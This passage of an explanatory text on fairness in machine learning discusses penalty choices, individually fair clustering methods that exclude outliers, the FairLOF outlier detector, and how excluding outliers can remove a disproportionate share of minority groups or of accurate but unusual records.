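| Penalty | People with a violation | Average error in salary |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ | 151 | 8,237 |
| $p = 4$ | 44 | 9,319 |
| Approximate maximum | 25 | 10,945 |

Focusing on the worst cases reduced the number of violations by more than 80%, but it made everyone's predictions less accurate and raised the average error by a third. Part of this effect may come from a stronger overall penalty, because the same residuals give a larger total at higher $p$ (0.18 for the ten people above at $p = 1$, and 0.51 at $p = 4$) and the penalty had the same weight relative to accuracy in all three models. Comparing models with equal average error would show how much the choice of $p$ contributes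 by itself.

This penalty protects people whose predictions are out of line with their neighbours'. It does nothing for isolated people, whose residuals stay at zero whatever $p$ is. One mistyped record with a large residual could also dominate the training, so the less someone trusts the records, the more reason they have to prefer trimming to a high $p$.

### Excluding outliers before forming groups

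The most drastic remedy is to delete outliers before doing anything else. Researchers have developed this approach in most detail for clustering, which divides people into groups around $k$ centres. A bank might offer similar loans to everyone in a group, or a government might put a nursing facility at each centre.

In clustering, individual fairness concerns how far each person is from a centre, rather than how a system treats pairs of people. By a definition from Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020), a clustering of $n$ people with $k$ centres is individually fair if everyone has a centre at least as close as their $n/k$-th nearest neighbour. The distance to that neighbour is the person's fair radius. With 1,000 people and 10 centres, everyone must have a centre no further away than their 100th nearest neighbour. People in sparse areas have larger fair radii than people in crowded ones.

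An outlier can pull a centre away from other people. Suppose an isolated house stands where three roads meet. Each road leads to a village with houses 10, 11 and 12 km from the junction. A fourth village, with two houses, lies far away. The government can afford four nursing centres for these 12 households, one per village, so everyone is entitled to a centre as close as their third-nearest neighbour. For the isolated house, that is 10 km. One village must therefore put its centre in the house nearest the junction instead of the middle one, and its villagers' distances from the centre then add up to 3 km instead of 2. Ignoring the isolated house would shorten that village's total distance by 1 km, but the isolated household would travel 1 km more.

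The method in *Linear Programming based Approximation to Individually Fair k-Clustering with Outliers* (Maity, Das and Dasgupta, 2024) chooses the centres, assigns people to them and can exclude about $m$ people as outliers. It aims to minimise the sum of squared distances to the nearest centre, or of plain distances in another version. Solving this optimisation problem exactly would take too long, so the method allows fractions, such as marking someone as 0.2 of an outlier, and rounds them afterwards.

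Maity and colleagues prove that, for the people who remain, the cost is at most 12 times the optimum with squared distances and 24 times with plain distances, and that each person has a centre within 16 times their fair radius. These limits are loose, and there is no limit on how many people the method excludes. It excludes everyone marked with any fraction above zero. In tests on samples of 1,000 records with $m = 10$, it excluded between 10 and 30.

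On one bank's customer data with ten centres, the new method, which excludes some people, lowered the clustering cost from 30.1 to 22.0. A standard outlier detector followed by the same clustering method lowered it to 24.0. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the new method excluded 23 people and the detector excluded 10. Some of the reduction is also automatic, since excluded people add nothing to the cost. The researchers created some of the outliers by adding random noise to 1% of the records, so the tests are closer to cases of data error than to cases of unusual people.

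*Local Search-based Individually Fair Clustering with Outliers* (Maity, Das and Dasgupta, 2025) presents a faster method. It first discards the $m$ people with the largest fair radii, then improves the centres by swapping them one at a time. It also discards further people who are far from every centre whenever this lowers the clustering cost enough. The table compares its results for ten centres with those of LSPP, a closely related method that keeps everyone. To get the ratio, each person's distance to the nearest centre is divided by their fair radius, and the table gives the largest result. A ratio of 1 or less is fair.

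| Dataset | Cost, keeping everyone | Cost, with exclusion | Ratio, keeping everyone | Ratio, with exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 61,400 | 45,000 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Bank | 30,200 | 10,000 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Skin | 92,700 | 61,000 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

The method discarded 495 and 707 records from Adult and Bank, which have about 40,000 records each, though the paper's text and one of its tables disagree about which number belongs to which dataset. It discarded 14,000 of the 240,000 records in Skin, or 5.8%. Exclusion lowered the cost considerably, but on Adult and Bank it improved fairness for the remaining people only slightly. An older method that excludes nobody reached ratios of 1.2, 1.2 and 1.1 on samples of 4,000 records.

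The 2025 paper also proves that the cost is within a constant factor of the optimum, and it limits the number of people discarded to

$$m + \frac{mk}{\epsilon} \log(n\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest distance in the data divided by the smallest, and $\epsilon$ sets how much each step must improve the cost. This limit is no protection in practice. With the paper's own settings for Adult ($m = 400$, $k = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$), it exceeds 400 million people. Even the largest $\epsilon$ that the proof allows gives more than 150,000, about four times the size of the dataset.

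Neither method specifies what happens to the people it excludes. They still need a loan offer or a nurse, but they have no guaranteed limit on their distance to a centre.

### Whom exclusion removes

People with large fair radii have few others near them, either geographically or in their features. If such people are more common in one group than another, excluding them removes a larger share of that group. For example, if a lender excludes 10 of its 1,000 applicants and six of them belong to a minority of 100, the minority loses 6% of its members and the majority loses about 0.4%.

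*Fair Outlier Detection* (Deepak P and Abraham, 2020) explains how this can happen with a popular detector, the local outlier factor. The detector estimates the density around each person as roughly one divided by the average distance to their nearest neighbours. It then divides the average density around those neighbours by the density around the person. A result well above 1 marks an outlier.

Their example is a dataset with 75% men and 25% women, in which people of the same sex tend to have more similar records. Suppose a man and a woman are equally unusual in every way that matters. The man's nearest neighbours are mostly men and therefore close to him, while the woman's include both sexes because there are fewer women to choose from. Suppose also that neighbours of the same sex are at distance 1 and others at distance 2. If the man's four neighbours are all men and the woman's are one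 woman and three men, the average distances are 1 for him and 1.75 for her. If the density around every neighbour is 1, these averages are also their outlier factors, so the detector would pick the woman first.

The bias can also go the other way. If the designers of a metric thought only about men and women, the metric might place people of other genders close together in the feature space. Each would then have close neighbours, and the detector would miss real outliers among them. So the metric affects which group has more people excluded. The face images discussed earlier show that the problem is not limited to one detector or to invented examples.

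Deepak P and Abraham propose a corrected detector, FairLOF, which aims to give each group the same share of the outliers as it has of the data. It shortens a person's distance to their $k$-th nearest neighbour by multiplying it by

$$1 - \lambda \times W \times D \times V.$$

$V$ is the share of the person's neighbours who belong to other groups, $D$ is the person's own group's share of the data, $W$ reflects how unevenly the ordinary detector treats the groups, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. With $\lambda = 1$ and $W = 0.5$, the woman in the example gets a reduction of $0.5 \times 0.25 \times 0.75$, or 9%. Someone from a group that makes up 1% of the data, with almost no neighbours from that group, gets a reduction of only 0.5%. Deepak P and Abraham included $D$ to stop very small groups from getting an extreme correction, but as a result the smallest groups get hardly any help.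 Deepak P and Abraham report significant gains in fairness on real datasets, sometimes with only a marginal loss in detection quality.

Flagging the same proportion of each group as outliers is a reasonable aim when being flagged brings a burden, such as an extra security check. Deepak P and Abraham defend this aim by arguing that people don't choose their sex or ethnicity, so nobody should bear more of the burden because of it. Equal proportions are not enough when outliers are excluded from a fairness audit. Removing the same proportion of men and women still removes the people with the fewest comparators, so the audit can't detect how the model treats them.

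### When a record is wrong

The case for excluding outliers is strongest when a record is plainly false, because nobody has a claim to be treated according to a false value. The 2024 clustering paper mentions surveys of children under five in which some weights are negative and others are 100 kg. A government that used such figures to place nursing centres could put them in the wrong places.

The 2025 paper gives a second reason for exclusion, the "abnormal spending habits" of a few bank customers. These customers exist, though, and their records may be accurate. Excluding them may give the other customers more suitable loans, but it disadvantages the customers with unusual habits. Neither clustering method can distinguish false records from accurate but unusual ones, since both use only distances. They could remove a correct record of a very rich customer and keep a false one that looks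 ordinary, such as a weight of 12 kg for a child who weighs 15 kg.

Knowledge of the subject is a better guide to errors than distance from other data points. A health ministry can reject any weight that is impossible for a child's age, however common such entries are, and keep any weight that is merely rare. It should also check where the rejected records come from. If one district's clinics have faulty scales, deleting their records would leave that district's children out of the plan. When a child's weight is impossible but the address is correct, the ministry can discard only the weight and keep the child in the plan.
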